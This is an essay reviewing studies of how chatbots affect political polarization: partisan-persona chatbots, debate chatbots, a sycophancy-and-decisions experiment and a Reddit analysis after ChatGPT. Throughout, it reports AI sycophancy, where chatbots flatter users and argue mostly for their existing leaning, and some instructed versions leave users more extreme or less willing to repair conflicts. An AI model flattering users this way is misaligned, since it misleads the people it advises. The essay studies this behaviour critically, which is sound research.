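Lira Luttges and colleagues found a 4.3-point rise in warmth after 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. The chatbot had been told to answer as a typical member of the other party. Everyone had the same kind of conversation, so there was no control group.

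In a later experiment, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 afterward, compared with 17.0 for those who chatted about cats and dogs and 17.1 for those who played Space Invaders. In another experiment, ratings were 9.75 points higher than in the cats-and-dogs group right after the chat and 1.03 points higher a week later. The 95% confidence interval for the later difference runs from −0.41 to 2.47, so the effect may have disappeared by then.

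The chatbots were inaccurate. On a 5-point scale of concern for the environment when shopping, the "Republican" chatbot's answers averaged 3.08, while those of real Republicans averaged 3.73. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as even less concerned than the chatbot's answers suggested, so talking to it made their view more accurate. An auditor who compared the chatbot with real Republicans would have judged it a caricature, even though talking to it made Democrats like Republicans more.

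The team had GPT-5.4-mini score all 4,012 conversations from four of its studies to find out what set these chatbots apart. The model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how far the chatbot contradicted stereotypes of the other side, how specific its information was, how much empathy it showed and how friendly it was. Chatbots representing the other party averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs chatbots. The scores for empathy and friendliness were much less consistent. In the experiment with Space Invaders, the "Republican" chatbot was slightly less empathetic than the cats-and-dogs chatbot, yet it was the one that improved feelings toward Republicans.

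Friendliness is therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's effect on hostility. It's harder to conclude that contradicting stereotypes caused the effect. A chatbot that argues about cats has little opportunity to contradict stereotypes about Republicans, so a large gap in how often the chatbots did so was almost inevitable. Lira Luttges and colleagues also found that people's beliefs became more accurate after conversations that contradicted more stereotypes, which is better evidence. But they didn't vary the content at random, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

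Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party separately from its opinion. They tested a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with the participant and one from the participant's own party that disagreed. Talking to the disagreeing chatbot lowered affective polarization by 3.12 points compared with talking to an agreeing one from the same party. Most of the drop came from people cooling toward their own side, by 2.28 points. With the agreeing chatbot from the opposing party, most of it came from people warming to the other side, by 4.27 points. Measuring only the gap between people's feelings toward the two sides would not have shown this difference.

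The experiment's baseline, a fellow partisan who agreed with the participant, is its closest match to a sycophantic political assistant. Kim and colleagues chose it because people mostly discuss politics with those who share their views. But the experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether agreement from one's own side increases polarization or has no effect on it. The baseline also differs from an ordinary assistant, which doesn't claim to belong to a party.

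Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether arguing about politics with a chatbot improves people's attitudes toward the other side. Most of their 527 American participants exchanged arguments with a chatbot on a topic such as postal voting or oil drilling, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers told some people to defend their own view and others the opposite one. The chatbot argued against the position the participant was defending, and either debated to win or discussed the issue cooperatively.

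Participants who defended their own view to the chatbot showed the larger drop in affective polarization, by 0.21 SD. The researchers had expected arguing against one's own beliefs, as teachers often have students do in classroom debates, to work better. A likely reason for the result is that participants who defended their own view heard the chatbot make the case for the other side, while those who argued against it heard opinions they already held.

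Among people defending their own view, debate and discussion reduced polarization about equally. It fell from its starting level by 0.34 SD after debates and 0.27 SD after discussions, so combativeness alone didn't make a conversation harmful. Among people arguing against their own view, discussion reduced polarization by 0.26 SD more than debate did.

Across all conditions, talking to a chatbot had no clear advantage over writing an essay, although 58 essay writers are too few for a precise comparison. People who defended their own view against a chatbot ended up supporting democratic norms 0.35 SD less than people who defended it in an essay. The chatbot group's hostility toward opponents had fallen, so an evaluation that measured only hostility would have missed this difference.

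### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer

These chatbots all had unusual instructions. The best test of something like an ordinary assistant is an economics study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, which included choosing investments, sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and deciding how far to support a public policy. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to a chatbot, or after talking to one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

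For each task, the researchers took the gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions. If advice pushes people further the way they already lean, the gap should be wider with a chatbot than without one:

$$\text{convergence} = \text{gap}_{\text{no chatbot}} - \text{gap}_{\text{chatbot}}$$

Suppose people can share \$10 with a stranger. Without a chatbot, those leaning toward generosity give \$5 and those leaning toward keeping the money give \$1, a gap of \$4. After talking to a chatbot, the two groups give \$4.60 and \$1.20, which narrows the gap by 60 cents to \$3.40.

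The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, participants' choices converged by 0.22 SD on average. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers who had not yet seen the results, and 82.3% of them predicted that choices would move further apart.

Participants converged less with the extra-sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, but they didn't end up detectably further apart than people who had no chatbot.

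Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people can learn from slanted advice if they know it is slanted. If a friend praises all your plans, you ignore the praise but notice when he says the fees look high. Two results support this explanation. The ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer, and choices converged more when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery.

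To check whether their chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model's first reply was about as sycophantic as theirs. This makes the experiment a better guide to deployed assistants than one using a chatbot specially built to flatter, though first replies don't show how a model behaves after a user has complained for an hour.

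The results partly conflict with those of Rathje, Ye and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbots did make opinions more extreme. Both teams found that chatbots not told to flatter didn't have this effect on average, so the disagreement is about heavy sycophancy. Familiarity with the subject might explain it. People who have just read about an unfamiliar investment task can learn a lot from even a biased adviser, but those who have argued about gun control for years have probably heard most of the facts on both sides.

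The teams also reached different conclusions about what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Rathje's team and Cheng's team found that people preferred sycophancy, but they compared it with chatbots that challenged or criticized the user. People may like an adviser who mostly supports them but find constant flattery tiresome.

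Convergence is an average, so some participants' choices may have diverged while more converged. The experiment also provides little evidence about hostility, because most of the tasks have no political out-group and it measured what people chose, not how they felt about those who chose differently.

### Reddit after ChatGPT

Laboratory conversations last minutes, and participants know that researchers are watching. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues instead compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they report that liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side.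 They also report that comments became less hostile and less toxic.

ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so the researchers had no group of Reddit users without it. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change over the same months of a comparison period from the change around ChatGPT's release. This removes ordinary seasonal changes but not the effects of other events in late 2022, most obviously the November midterm elections. The researchers report several checks suggesting that neither the elections nor a general rise in polarization caused their findings.

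They also estimated who was using ChatGPT, which Reddit doesn't record, from signs such as longer comments and more predictable wording. These signs increased most among people who commented rarely. In the tables of an earlier version of the paper, the ideological shift was also nearly four times as large among these people as among frequent commenters. This match supports the idea that ChatGPT contributed to the shift.

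Hostility followed the opposite pattern, falling about three times as much among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, as among rare ones. Toxicity fell clearly in only one of the four groups (frequent and rare commenters on each side). The later version also reports that even comments that people had apparently written themselves became more civil. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite machine-written comments changed the forum's norms and so made everyone behave better. But if hostility fell for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a campaign, we would also expect it to fall among people who didn't use ChatGPT. The evidence that ChatGPT made the forum more civil is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made comments more partisan.

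Sycophancy explains the partisan shift. Comments that seemed machine-assisted tended to adopt the political slant of whatever they were replying to. This strengthened the shared view in replies to someone on the same side and softened the disagreement in replies to an opponent. Same-side replies had the larger effect overall.

The slant score may exaggerate this echo. It compares a comment's words and phrases with those each party used in Congress in 2021, so, like Bisbee and colleagues' count of partisan terms, it counts repeating a phrase to refute it as agreement. Language models often restate what they are answering, so their replies would be especially prone to this error.

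The paper's use of "affective polarization" is also misleading, because the researchers measured hostility in comments, not the commenters' feelings. Someone who despises Republicans might ask ChatGPT to tidy up an angry reply, which would make the comment more polite without changing how its author feels.

### Agreement, extremity and hostility

Put side by side, the results don't line up on a single scale from harmless to harmful:

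| Study | What the chatbot did | Opinions or choices | Relations with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje, Ye and colleagues | Had no special instructions | No clear change in extremity | Not reported |
| Rathje, Ye and colleagues | Agreed, as instructed | More extreme and more certain | Not reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approved of the user's conduct, as instructed | Surer of being in the right | Less willing to repair a conflict |
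| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Posed as an opponent | More accurate beliefs about opponents | Warmer toward opponents |
| Kim and colleagues | Posed as an opponent who agreed | No change on the issue | Warmer toward opponents |
| Zhu and colleagues | Argued against the user | Closer to the other side | Less affective polarization |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Advised with typical sycophancy | Closer together | Not reported |
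| Reddit study | Helped to write some comments | Comments further apart | Less hostile comments |

*Cheng and colleagues' results are relative to a critical chatbot, and Kim and colleagues' to an agreeing member of the user's own party.*

A sycophancy score can't replace a measure of extremity, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot mostly took the user's side and people's choices still moved closer together. A measure of extremity can't replace a measure of hostility either, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study felt warmer toward their opponents without changing any of their opinions, and the Reddit comments became more partisan but less hostile.

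A chatbot's manner is also a poor substitute for measuring whether it changes users' hostility. Chatbots that debated to win reduced polarization among people defending their own views, while replies that took the user's side left people less inclined to apologize than critical replies did. A company's report that its new model is less sycophantic or more polite therefore doesn't show that the model makes people less hostile.

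None of these experiments measured how people felt about political opponents after asking an assistant, in its deployed form, their own angry questions about them. Such an experiment would need two comparison groups, one that talks to the assistant about something else and one that doesn't use it. Participants would rate each side separately, along with any specific person they had complained about. Researchers would also have to survey them again weeks later, because most of the improvements in the earlier experiments had faded by then and any harm might fade just as quickly.
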